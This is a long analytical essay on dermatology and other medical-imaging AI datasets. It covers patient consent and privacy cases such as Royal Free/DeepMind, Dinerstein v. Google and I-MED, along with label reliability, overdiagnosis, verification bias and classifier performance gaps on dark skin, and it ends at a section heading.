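*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) describes how Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), later used to reveal large errors on dark skin, were prepared for release. Staff had photographed each lesion from about six inches away, usually with a clinic phone. Four board-certified dermatologists independently checked the pictures for full faces, identifiable tattoos, unique jewellery and labels that might reveal a name, and the team then cropped the images further. Stanford's ethics board had approved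 the study, and the review was part of an expert determination under HIPAA.

Having four reviewers check every image is practical for a set of 656. Doing the same for the 401,059 lesions in SLICE-3D would take more than 2,200 hours of reviewers' time, even at five seconds per image. SLICE-3D largely avoids the problem because its crops are too small to show a face. But crops that small can't capture a rash covering someone's back, so the safest pictures to publish tend to be of single lesions, which the archives already have many of.

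Cropping protects a patient's identity without giving the patient any say. Three disputes over hospital data turned on that difference.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In October 2015 the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London, sent identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The records covered admissions, test and X-ray orders, results and some notes typed by staff. A live feed continued until September 2017. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury.

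According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google* (2024), none of the patients in the case knew of the transfer when it took place, and nobody asked for their consent. The hospital also did not use the legal mechanism that allows the health service to share confidential records without consent in specific circumstances. The contract allowed Google and DeepMind to use the data for more than patient care.

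Royal Free London states that Streams used no AI, only a simple decision tree common to the whole health service, though the dispute is often taken as a warning about AI. DeepMind got ethics approval for a separate machine-learning project on kidney injury but, according to the companies' evidence, never pursued it.

The hospital argued that testing the app counted as direct care, for which doctors may share records without asking each time. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), disagreed. The commissioner announced the findings in *Royal Free* (2017), writing that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use. She could have fined the hospital but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to put matters right. Suleyman and King (2017) admitted on DeepMind's behalf, in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*,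 that the company had built for doctors and nurses and had not thought of itself as accountable to patients.

In 2018, lawyers hired by the hospital for an audit concluded that it had not breached its duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient data, still did not accept that the testing was direct care. By July 2019, the ICO had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was then handling data.

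Andrew Prismall, a patient, sued in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million. Both sides accepted that such an action could succeed only if every member had a realistic claim, so the judge had to consider the weakest possible claim, such as that of someone whose record held trivial details of a brief visit that they had already made public. She dismissed the case in 2023. Prismall lost his appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal* (2024). The Court of Appeal said it had not decided whether individual patients had valid claims.

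### Dinerstein v. Google

The University of Chicago gave Google the electronic records of every adult its hospital treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Google wanted to train models to predict readmissions and other medical events. The university removed names and other direct identifiers but left in the dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. An archive of photographs with its dates intact would raise the same privacy problem as these written records.

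Patients in Chicago, unlike those at the Royal Free, were given written terms for the use of their information. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in 2015, signed an admission form agreeing that his medical information "may be used and shared for research" if an ethics board approved it. He also agreed that he would not be paid if the research had commercial value. In a separate privacy notice, the hospital promised to get written permission before selling his information. An ethics board had approved the study without patients being asked again.

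Dinerstein argued that Google could identify the patients by matching the dates of their visits to location data from their phones. He did not allege that it had done so, and the contract forbade it. The District Court was more receptive to his argument that the university had sold the records. In return for them, the university had received a perpetual licence to use the trained models in its own research. The court found it plausible that this licence was payment, which would make the transfer a sale and break the promise to obey federal law, but it still dismissed the lawsuit.

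An appeal court upheld the dismissal in July 2023, but on different grounds. According to Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*, it held that Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown the kind of actual or imminent injury required to sue in federal court. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) quotes the judges' description of the transfer as "an event that caused him no harm". The case therefore left open whether a hospital that trades records for a model is selling them. That question matters because hospitals have good reason to want such models.

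### I-MED and Harrison.ai

I-MED, Australia's largest imaging network, shared patient images with Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it handed over somewhat under 30 million imaging studies, including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds, and a similar number of reports. Annalise.ai's best-known product reads chest X-rays, and InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that it was trained on more than 800,000 images.

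I-MED did not tell its patients or ask their permission. It argued that it did not need to, because de-identified data are not personal information under Australian law. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) made inquiries after press reports in September 2024, and its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* describes in unusual detail how I-MED de-identified the data. I-MED ran text recognition over the records, scrambled names and ID numbers with a one-way code (a hash), shifted dates at random, and grouped unusual values so that no patient stood out. It blacked out text within each scan and around its edges. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from identifying anyone or passing the data on.

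The process failed in a very small number of cases. Annalise.ai noticed and reported these, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. In July 2025 the commissioner closed the inquiries without further action, satisfied that the risk of re-identification was low enough. I-MED welcomed the outcome in *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* and maintained that it had followed best practice. The OAIC called the case an example of good privacy practice, but stated that this was not an endorsement and that it could still investigate.

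Of the three, only the Royal Free sent records that named the patients, and it was the only one where a regulator found a breach. Whether images can legally be shared without patients' permission therefore depends mostly on de-identification, which may be less permanent than its legal treatment implies. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it reached an AUC of 0.99 on a public collection. Anyone with a named X-ray of a patient could use such a network to look for that patient in an "anonymous" set. They would need both the named X-ray and access to the set, so a contract that limits who holds the data adds protection, and open publication is riskier than a private transfer.

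### Pictures taken from atlases and the web

The patients in online atlases had even less say. A doctor took the picture, perhaps decades ago, and the patient may have signed a form that allowed its use in teaching. It is often impossible to establish whether the form covered publication on the internet, and it is very unlikely to have covered machine learning. Fitzpatrick17k and the web-derived Derm1M consist largely of such images.

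A copyright licence does not replace the patient's permission. HAM10000, for example, has a Creative Commons licence that permits non-commercial copying, but such licences cover copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer or the hospital. The GDPR has an exception for health data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but a picture that a doctor uploaded to an atlas does not obviously qualify.

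Journals may apply stricter rules than dataset builders do. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) checked three popular skin datasets for errors. The journal left eight figures out of the published version because of its policy on human data, although the datasets remained in circulation.

General web scrapes can also include medical photographs. In September 2022 the news site Ars Technica reported that an American artist with a rare genetic disease had found photographs of her face in LAION-5B, a list of billions of links to images that developers use to train image generators. Her doctor had taken the pictures in 2013 for her medical file, and she had consented only to that use. It is unclear how they got onto the web. Because LAION holds only links, she would have had to get the websites hosting the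 pictures to take them down.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

Patients who consent can usually withdraw their consent later. Under the GDPR, withdrawal stops further use that relied on the consent but does not make earlier use unlawful, and researchers can refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. Under HIPAA, a patient can revoke an authorization except where the hospital has already acted on it. A curator can remove an image from future versions of a dataset but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

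The model is a harder problem. After *T* training steps the weights are

*w*_T = *w*₀ − α(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_T)

where *g*ₜ is the slope of the loss at step *t*. It might seem that a developer could subtract the steps that used one patient's picture. But the developer calculated every later slope at weights which that picture had already shifted, so its influence runs through all the remaining terms. The only certain way to remove it is to train again without the picture.

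*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reduce the retraining needed when a patient withdraws. The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Only the model trained on that patient's images then needs retraining. The drawback is that each model has fewer examples of rare cases to learn from. Fitzpatrick17k has 60 malignant images of type VI skin, so a split into 20 would leave each model with about three.

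Regulators can order the deletion of models as well as pictures. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on customers' photographs without proper consent. If a hospital lets patients withdraw "at any time" but is not prepared to pay for retraining, its consent form should probably explain that withdrawal will not change a finished model.

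### Who says yes

If asking were free of side effects, there would be little case for skipping it. The trouble is that the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Let *r* be the share of patients who agree, and let *m* be the average of whatever the dataset is meant to measure. A dataset made up only of those who agreed is wrong by

(1 − *r*) × (*m*_agreed − *m*_others)

so the error grows with the share missing and with how unusual the missing people are.

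Tu, Willison and colleagues (2004) studied a Canadian stroke registry in which nurses had to obtain patients' consent. Only about half of eligible patients took part, even after the registry improved its methods. Of those who took part, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the rest, partly because the sickest patients were the hardest to ask. If exactly half took part, the death rate among all eligible patients would be 14.3%, more than twice the registry's figure. An image archive that asked melanoma patients for consent years later would likewise lose its fatal cases.

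That was an extreme case. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009) pooled 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their medical records, and about two-thirds agreed. Those who agreed differed from those who did not in age, sex, race, income and health, but in no consistent direction, so a curator cannot correct for the bias in advance. Even an unbiased loss of one-third would make results from a small dataset less precise. Daneshjou and colleagues found only 48 malignant images of skin types V and VI in ten years of biopsies. With 32, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% would widen from about 8 percentage points to 10.

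People from under-represented groups would not necessarily refuse. Wendler, Kington and colleagues (2006) compared consent rates in 20 health studies covering more than 70,000 people and found only small differences between ethnic groups. Researchers had more often failed to invite minority patients than to persuade them. SCIN attracted too few minority contributors, but it recruited through advertisements, which are a weaker invitation than a request from a patient's own doctor.

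Failing to ask patients' permission can also skew a dataset, because people who lose trust may withhold their records. In June 2021 more than a million people in England opted out of sharing theirs, after the health service announced a plan to copy family doctors' files with little public explanation. Sometimes a single community loses trust. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood for diabetes research and later learned that university researchers had used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land, and in 2010 the university paid a settlement.

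Surveys suggest that most patients object less to research than to certain users of their data. In *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), a British survey by Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, just over half of respondents supported companies using health data for research, while about one in six objected under any circumstances. When consent is waived, researchers can use the images of patients who would object, without finding out who they are.

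Broad consent is the answer closest to existing practice. The patient agrees once to storage and to future research that nobody can yet specify. UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* describes the American version, under which an ethics board needs to do only a limited review. If a patient refuses broad consent, a board may not waive consent for that patient later, so the hospital has to keep track of every refusal. Chicago's admission form amounted to broad consent, and it also shows the weakness of this approach, since someone being admitted to hospital is in no position to negotiate a paragraph on research.

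Data trusts let a body that acts for the patients decide. INSIGHT, a British collection of eye images led by Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, has a panel that includes members of the public and advises on requests to use its data. Such a panel can turn down a particular company, which patients cannot do through a form they signed years earlier, though few patients will know that the panel exists. Community partnership goes further and involves local clinics and patient groups before anyone takes a picture. This seems the most promising approach for groups that archives miss, because datasets need new photographs of them anyway. But it is slow, and there is little evidence yet on how many more people it brings in.

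Paying patients has the least support in law. Dinerstein claimed a lost royalty, but the District Court found that he had shown no property right in his records and no loss of his own. Paying for each picture might also pressure poorer patients to agree. A hospital could instead cover the costs that keep people away, such as travel, lost wages and a follow-up visit for any suspicious-looking lesion. The follow-up visit would also help developers by giving them a firmer diagnosis than a photograph can.

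## How far can the labels be trusted?

Image labels rest on reference standards of very different quality. The table ranks the usual ones, from most to least reliable for suspected cancer.

| Reference standard | Where the label comes from | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Histopathology | A pathologist examines removed tissue | Pathologists disagree about borderline lesions, and doctors don't remove lesions that look harmless |
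| Follow-up | Doctors watch a lesion and call it benign if it stays the same | A slow cancer may not change in the time allowed |
| Experts' agreement on an image | Several doctors judge the picture | Doctors with the same blind spot agree on the wrong answer |
| Atlas caption | A curator copies the printed diagnosis | Nobody can check who made the diagnosis, or how |
| Text of a report | Software searches a doctor's report for diagnoses | The software misreads sentences, and doctors leave out findings that are already known |

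A dermatologist who examines the whole patient and sees whether a treatment works may label a rash more accurately than a pathologist who examines a small piece of tissue. Chronic eczema and psoriasis, for example, can look alike under a microscope.

Many datasets mix these standards. Of the 10,015 labels in HAM10000, 5,340 are based on histopathology, 3,704 on follow-up, 902 on agreement between experts and 69 on confocal microscopy, which shows the cells of living skin. The follow-up labels are all for moles that did not change over three visits or 18 months. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (2020) describes looser rules for the ISIC 2020 challenge. Every malignant label in that dataset is based on a pathology report, but contributors could call an unbiopsied lesion benign if experts agreed, or if it showed no malignant change for six months.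 Six months is short, because some melanomas on sun-damaged faces grow for years before they invade. Under either set of rules, any melanoma that enters the dataset without a biopsy is labelled benign.

### Where pathologists disagree

Histopathology is the best available standard for diagnosing melanoma, but it is much less reliable than its usual name, the gold standard, suggests. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues asked 187 American pathologists to diagnose 240 biopsies of moles and melanomas. Between 36 and 39 of them independently examined each slide. They used an average of ten different diagnostic terms per biopsy, and for one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different terms.

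The team sorted the terms into five classes by the treatment each requires, then compared the answers with the consensus of three specialists. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without knowing they had seen them before.

| Class | Example | Agreed with the specialists | Repeated their own first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
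| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

Some of these disagreements, such as whether a mole is mildly or moderately abnormal, would hardly affect a classifier, but others would. When the specialists had diagnosed a thin invasive melanoma, 15% of the pathologists' readings put it in class I or II.

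The pathologists could not ask for a second opinion or extra stains, and Elmore and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult biopsies. To correct for that choice, the team reweighted the results to match a large health plan in which 83% of such biopsies are class I. With that mix, the specialists would confirm about 83% of all diagnoses. But they would move 16% of the patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma down to class I or II, so an archive's melanoma labels are less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

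Developers then have to turn the five classes into two labels. ISIC 2020 labels melanoma in situ, which has not grown below the top layer of the skin, as melanoma and severely abnormal moles as benign. Both belong to class III, so a classifier has to learn to separate cases within a class on which pathologists often disagree.

Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, found much the same among leading experts. Eight of them read slides of 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals and classified each as invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, mole or "other". All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They were unanimous on only ten of the 73 lesions finally labelled melanoma in situ. The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital's original one in 14.9% of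 cases.

A panel's labels can still depend on one person's judgement. Where fewer than five experts agreed, the most experienced one decided, and he settled 37 of the 199 invasive melanomas this way. He also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel. The panel may also have been wrong in some cases where it overruled a hospital, because it worked without special stains. One hospital, which used such stains routinely and had two people check every melanoma, differed from the panel in 5.7% of cases, against 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare.

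Diagnostic standards also shift over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, a review, describes a Boston study in which pathologists re-read 20-year-old slides without seeing the first diagnosis. They reclassified about a third of the abnormal moles as melanoma. An archive that covers two decades, like HAM10000's, may therefore contain similar lesions with opposite labels.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

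Labels could mislead even if pathologists agreed perfectly. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argued that models trained on cancer labels reproduce the overdiagnosis in those labels. Overdiagnosis means finding something that meets the microscopic definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death. A pathologist cannot tell from the appearance of cells what they would have done if left alone.

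They argue that a model trained on "cancer" and "not cancer" learns to find whatever pathologists call cancer, harmless or not. They also argue that if the model picks out subtler lesions than doctors do, doctors will biopsy more of them and pathologists will find more borderline cancers. Adamson and Welch made this second point about mammograms in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. Cancer World's *artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* adds that cheap, fast image analysis may lead doctors to order more tests.

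There is good evidence that overdiagnosis of melanoma is common. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Danish study in which diagnoses of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019. Biopsies also increased, while deaths from melanoma stayed level. An Australian team estimated that 67% to 76% of melanomas in situ in Australia are overdiagnosed. These estimates are based on population trends and depend on assumptions about how many cancers there would have been without the extra testing. Deaths might also have been higher without early removal.

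If the 70% figure is right, though, a classifier that finds 100 out of 100 melanomas in situ has a sensitivity of 100%, but at most 30 of those patients can benefit. Nobody can tell which 30, because doctors remove nearly all such lesions before anyone can see how they would develop. The lack of data on these outcomes is a serious obstacle to fixing the labels.

Adamson and Welch proposed a third label, for lesions on which pathologists disagree. A diverse panel would read each biopsy, and the training set would separate the disputed lesions from those that everyone calls cancer and those that nobody does. Patients with disputed lesions might then choose milder treatment. The idea is sensible, but disagreement is only a rough guide to whether a lesion is harmless. A panel can unanimously diagnose a cancer that would never have spread. The disputed group can also only grow as readers are added,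 because a single dissent is enough to put a lesion in it.

Others would rather change medical practice than the labels. Kittler (2021) wrote *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* in response to a later article by Welch, Adamson and a colleague, who suggested not biopsying pigmented lesions under 6 millimetres. Kittler, who helped to build HAM10000, accepts that melanoma went from being underdiagnosed to overdiagnosed. But he rejects the size limit, because trained doctors can confidently recognise some smaller melanomas under dermoscopy. He blames overdiagnosis on poor training, fear of lawsuits and payment rules that reward removing lesions, and he wants expert panels to review laboratories that diagnose unusually many melanomas. Such reviews would improve future labels, but not those already in the archives.

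The definition of melanoma may also change. *Experts Urge Reclassifying Some Melanoma as Precancer to Prevent Overtreatment* (Flinn, 2025) reports that New York dermatologists have proposed calling melanoma in situ a precancer, as doctors did before 1985. Developers could adapt easily if their datasets recorded how deep each melanoma went, but most public datasets do not, according to *AI Dermatology's Unfulfilled Promise* (Zeuner and Brinker, 2026). With only the label "melanoma", a developer cannot distinguish a lesion that was almost certainly harmless from one that was likely to kill.

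### What happens when only worrying lesions get a biopsy

A biopsy-proven dataset also has verification bias. Doctors biopsy only lesions that worry them, so its benign lesions are mostly ones that looked like cancer. Doctors had removed all 792 lesions in the German study because they thought melanoma was at least possible, and 373 turned out to be moles. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in DDI, where every lesion had a biopsy.

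An invented example shows how this distorts a test. A clinic sees 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. Its doctors biopsy 18 of the melanomas and 100 suspicious benign lesions. They do not biopsy the other two melanomas, which look harmless, or the remaining 880 lesions, which are plainly benign. A classifier flags 17 of the 18 biopsied melanomas but neither of the two that were not biopsied. It correctly classifies as benign half of the suspicious benign lesions and 90% of the plainly benign ones.

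| | Biopsied lesions only | All lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 17 of 18 (94%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Specificity | 50 of 100 (50%) | 842 of 980 (86%) |

Testing on the biopsied set makes the classifier look better at finding cancer than it is, and much worse at recognizing benign lesions. A developer who responds to the poor result on benign lesions by raising the threshold for calling a lesion cancer will miss more cancers. Training on such a set is also risky, because it leaves out the ordinary freckles and moles that make up most of what people will photograph.

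Statisticians can correct for verification bias if they know why each lesion did or didn't get a biopsy. The reason is usually a doctor's impression of the lesion, which few archives record. Adding benign lesions labeled through follow-up or by experts partly makes up for the missing unbiopsied lesions, but these labels are less reliable than biopsy results. SLICE-3D goes furthest, by treating lesions without a biopsy as benign. With so many lesions, most of those labels are bound to be right, but any cancer that the doctors overlooked is also labeled benign.

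### Captions and judgements from a picture

Atlas images avoid the bias towards biopsied lesions, but they usually have no biopsy to confirm the label. When Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) released Fitzpatrick17k, they had a dermatologist check 504 randomly chosen images, and a second dermatologist confirmed the error rate. Of the images checked, 69.0% were judged clearly diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% mislabelled. Another 19.2% might have shown the condition but needed further tests, and 6.3% resembled it without being clearly diagnostic. About 2% fitted none of these groups.

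An error rate of 3.4% would mean about 560 wrong labels in the whole dataset. That rate is ordinary for machine-learning datasets. Abhishek and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 3.3% for ten popular datasets of everyday pictures, text and sound. But the 3.4% includes only errors that a dermatologist can see in the image. The reviewers had no pathology reports, and for about a quarter of the images they could not tell from the picture whether the label was right.

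Abhishek and colleagues later found errors without needing a dermatologist. They used software to search Fitzpatrick17k for near-identical images and found pairs labelled with different diagnoses or skin types. If two copies of one photograph have incompatible diagnoses, at least one of the diagnoses is wrong.

Asking several experts to label an image is better than copying a caption, but some cancers don't look like cancer, even to experts. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) describes a test in which dermatologists assessed dermoscopic images that every neural network in a group had misclassified. They recognised 53% of the melanomas among these, compared with 90% in a control group. Wrong labels probably don't explain the difference, because histopathology had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult images that came from HAM10000. If those dermatologists had been labelling the difficult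 images for a dataset, they would have mislabelled nearly half of the melanomas.

### When the errors differ between groups

Label noise does more harm when it is more common in one group of patients than in another. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists, who did not know the biopsy results, whether each lesion in the DDI images was benign or malignant. The dermatologists caught 72% of the malignancies on skin types I and II and 59% on types V and VI. For common diseases alone, they caught 93% and 62%.

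The size of this gap is uncertain. With 49 cancers in the lighter group and 48 in the darker one, the margin of error on the 13-point difference is about 19 points either way. The preprint gives a p-value below 0.00001, which looks far too small for those numbers. The p-value for common diseases, 0.0096, is more believable. The dermatologists also worked without the patient's history or the chance to touch the skin, and Daneshjou and colleagues say that the result does not measure how dermatologists perform in a clinic. However, many developers produce labels under similar conditions.

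Suppose dermatologists with these error rates label 100 cancers in each group. They would call 28 benign in the lighter group and 41 in the darker group. A model that copied their labels perfectly would miss the same cancers. Tested against labels made in the same way, it would still score 100% sensitivity in both groups, because the missed cancers would count as benign lesions. A better model that found all 100 cancers in the darker group would be scored as having 41 false alarms.

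Real models do not copy every mistake. If the dermatologists miss cancers at random, the model can't predict which ones, and training pushes its score towards the share of similar-looking images that have the label "malignant". With *p* as the true chance that a lesion is malignant and *s* as the dermatologists' sensitivity, and assuming that they never call a benign lesion malignant, that share is

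score = *s* × *p*

For a lesion with an 80% chance of being malignant, the model's score is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.58 on light skin and 0.59 × 0.8 = 0.47 on dark skin. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the patient with light skin and clears the patient with dark skin, although their risk is the same. Adding more images labelled in this way would make the model produce the wrong score more consistently.

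Hekler and colleagues (2020) showed that testing a classifier against the kind of label it was trained on can hide such errors. They trained one classifier on dermatologists' majority votes and another on biopsy results for the same 804 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. Each was about 75% accurate against its own kind of label, but the classifier trained on votes was about 64% accurate against biopsy results.

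### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Chest X-ray datasets are much larger than skin datasets, mainly because nobody looked at most of the images to label them. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 X-rays, and its makers used software to search the radiologists' reports for 14 findings. They estimated the software's accuracy at more than 90%, but they measured this against the reports, not the X-rays. For *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at samples of the images. For most findings, the share of positive labels that were correct was 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the documentation stated.

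Better software would correct only some of these errors. Radiologists write for a doctor who already knows the patient, so "no change since yesterday" can refer to a collapsed lung without naming it. Doctors also diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, cough and blood tests, and the same white patch can be called "pneumonia" in one report and "consolidation" in another.

CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays and also takes its labels from reports, but it marks findings as uncertain where the radiologist hedged. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of training on these uncertain labels. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC was 0.858 when they counted uncertain cases as positive and 0.811 when they counted them as negative. For an enlarged heart, keeping "uncertain" as a separate class worked best. They also had radiologists label the test images directly, so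 errors in reading the reports could not inflate the scores.

Labels for retinal photographs can be wrong because graders miss small details. In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and the earliest signs are red dots that a grader can easily overlook. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) had three retinal specialists grade each test image separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. When the consensus differed from their original majority vote, the most common reason was that the majority had missed these dots (36%), followed by marks that were not disease (20%).

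A majority vote of three general ophthalmologists caught 83.8% of the cases graded as moderate or worse disease by adjudication. A grader who alone notices a sign can point it out in a discussion, but would be outvoted in a majority vote. The team then used adjudicated grades for a small set of images to tune its algorithm, and the AUC rose from 0.934 to 0.986, partly because the input images were also sharper.

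### The cost of better labels

The main difficulty in having several experts read each slide is the time it takes. Elmore and colleagues needed more than three years to collect their readings, since only one pathologist at a time could have each set of slides. Haggenmüller and colleagues put their slides online and finished in about eight months, but of the 18 experts they invited, 12 started and only eight completed all 800 slides. Those eight produced 6,400 readings, which would take about 213 hours at a guessed two minutes each. At the same rate, eight readings for each of the 25,331 training images in ISIC 2019 would take more than 6,700 hours, even if every image had a slide to read.

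Few developers can afford that, but they don't need it for every image. Krause and colleagues left most of their training labels as they were and had specialists concentrate on the tuning and test images. The test set seems the right place to start, because reliable test labels will reveal a model that has learned from bad ones. Developers can also reduce the work by having two experts read every case and calling in a third only where they differ. This misses cases where both make the same error, which may be common on dark skin. Adding more votes doesn't help much there either. If three dermatologists each caught 59% of cancers and erred independently, their majority vote would catch only 63%.

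Biopsying more lesions would give more reliable labels, but it would scar patients who did not need a biopsy and add to overdiagnosis. Longer follow-up is a better choice for lesions that look harmless, though patients have to keep coming back.

### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote turns a five-to-three split into the same label as a unanimous verdict. Developers can keep the split by training on the votes themselves, known as soft labels. If *q* is the share of experts who chose each diagnosis and *p* is the model's score for it, the loss is

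*L* = −Σ *q* · log *p*

which is smallest when the scores equal the shares. For a lesion that five of eight pathologists call melanoma, training then pushes the score for melanoma towards 0.625 instead of 1. SCIN makes this possible for rashes, because it includes the ranked lists of possible diagnoses that its dermatologists gave, with weights.

Simple shares treat all experts as equally good. A method called expectation–maximization estimates each expert's reliability from the answers alone. It starts with a guess at the true labels, works out how often each expert matches them, recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable experts, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Suppose that it has rated one dermatologist as right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and that the feature in question is present in half of all images. The first dermatologist says it is absent and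 the other two say it is present. The chance that it is present is then

(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.2

so the method sides with the one against the two. *MultiTask Learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* (2024) uses an algorithm of this type for the dermoscopic signs of basal cell carcinoma, which no biopsy can confirm. The choice of labels matters in practice: Silva-Clavería and Matas (2024), in *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, report that a tool trained on one dermatologist's labels performed differently from one trained on a standard inferred from four. But the method rewards agreement, so if all the experts overlook the same faint redness on dark skin, it will rate them as reliable.

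A dataset can also use broader labels where finer ones are guesswork. *Variability in the Histopathological Diagnosis of Non-Melanocytic Lesions Excised to Exclude Melanoma* discusses grouping several harmless growths that pathologists confuse under one term, such as "benign keratosis", as HAM10000 already does. However, a model trained on the merged label cannot learn a real difference that pathologists have not yet learned to see. Publishing every expert's original answer next to the merged label would be safer, since developers could regroup the cases when definitions change, and it takes almost no extra work once the experts have read the cases.

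## Do gaps in coverage cause worse diagnosis for the people left out?

Classifiers learn from datasets with few pictures of dark skin, and several tests have found that they make more mistakes on patients who have it. It is harder to show that the shortage of pictures causes these mistakes, because patients with dark skin also differ from other patients in which skin diseases bring them to a clinic, how those diseases look and how reliably doctors label them.

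### Three classifiers on 656 biopsied lesions

The best-known test used Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Daneshjou and colleagues searched ten years of biopsy records for lesions on skin of types V and VI. They tried to match each one to a lesion on skin of type I or II with the same diagnosis under the microscope, from a patient of the same sex and within ten years of the same age. The two diagnoses also had to fall within three years of each other, because phone cameras improved over the decade. When they found no such match, they accepted a lesion of a similar kind. The matched set has 207 images of dark skin, 48 of them malignant, and 208 of light skin, 49 of them malignant. The other 241 images, of skin types III and IV, are unmatched.

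They then ran three classifiers on the images. ModelDerm, which is available online, was trained mostly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm is a reconstruction of the 2017 Stanford network. The third was trained only on the dermoscopic images in HAM10000. Each classifier used the threshold that had worked best on its own earlier test data, much as a commercial product would.

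| | AUC in earlier tests | AUC on all of DDI | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Sensitivity, I–II | Sensitivity, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% |

These are the preprint's figures. The version that Daneshjou and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in August 2022 reached the same conclusions.

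All three classifiers also did badly on light skin. A shortage of dark-skin images in the training data cannot explain an AUC of 0.61 on skin types I and II, so most of the drop from the earlier scores must have other causes, such as harder lesions and a different kind of photograph.

DeepDerm's drop in sensitivity is the result that people quote most. It caught 34 of 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of 48 on dark skin. For a proportion *p* of *n* cases, Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple margin of error when *n* is small, gives the 95% interval as

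(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The interval for 11 of 48 runs from 13% to 37%, and the interval for 34 of 49 runs from 55% to 80%. The true sensitivity on dark skin is therefore quite uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

However, DeepDerm also flagged a smaller share of benign lesions on dark skin (32%) than on light skin (62%). It gave lower scores to dark-skinned patients whether or not they had cancer. A lower threshold for them would have caught more cancers, but with an AUC of 0.50 the network would have done no better than flagging lesions at random. The HAM10000 network flagged almost nothing in either group, so the gap shows up in its AUC but not in its sensitivity.

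The AUC is therefore the fairer comparison. The gaps in AUC are 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.12 to 0.14. Only the HAM10000 network's gap is clearly larger than zero. All three gaps are in the same direction, but they come from the same images, so they are not independent results.

### The cancers were not the same cancers

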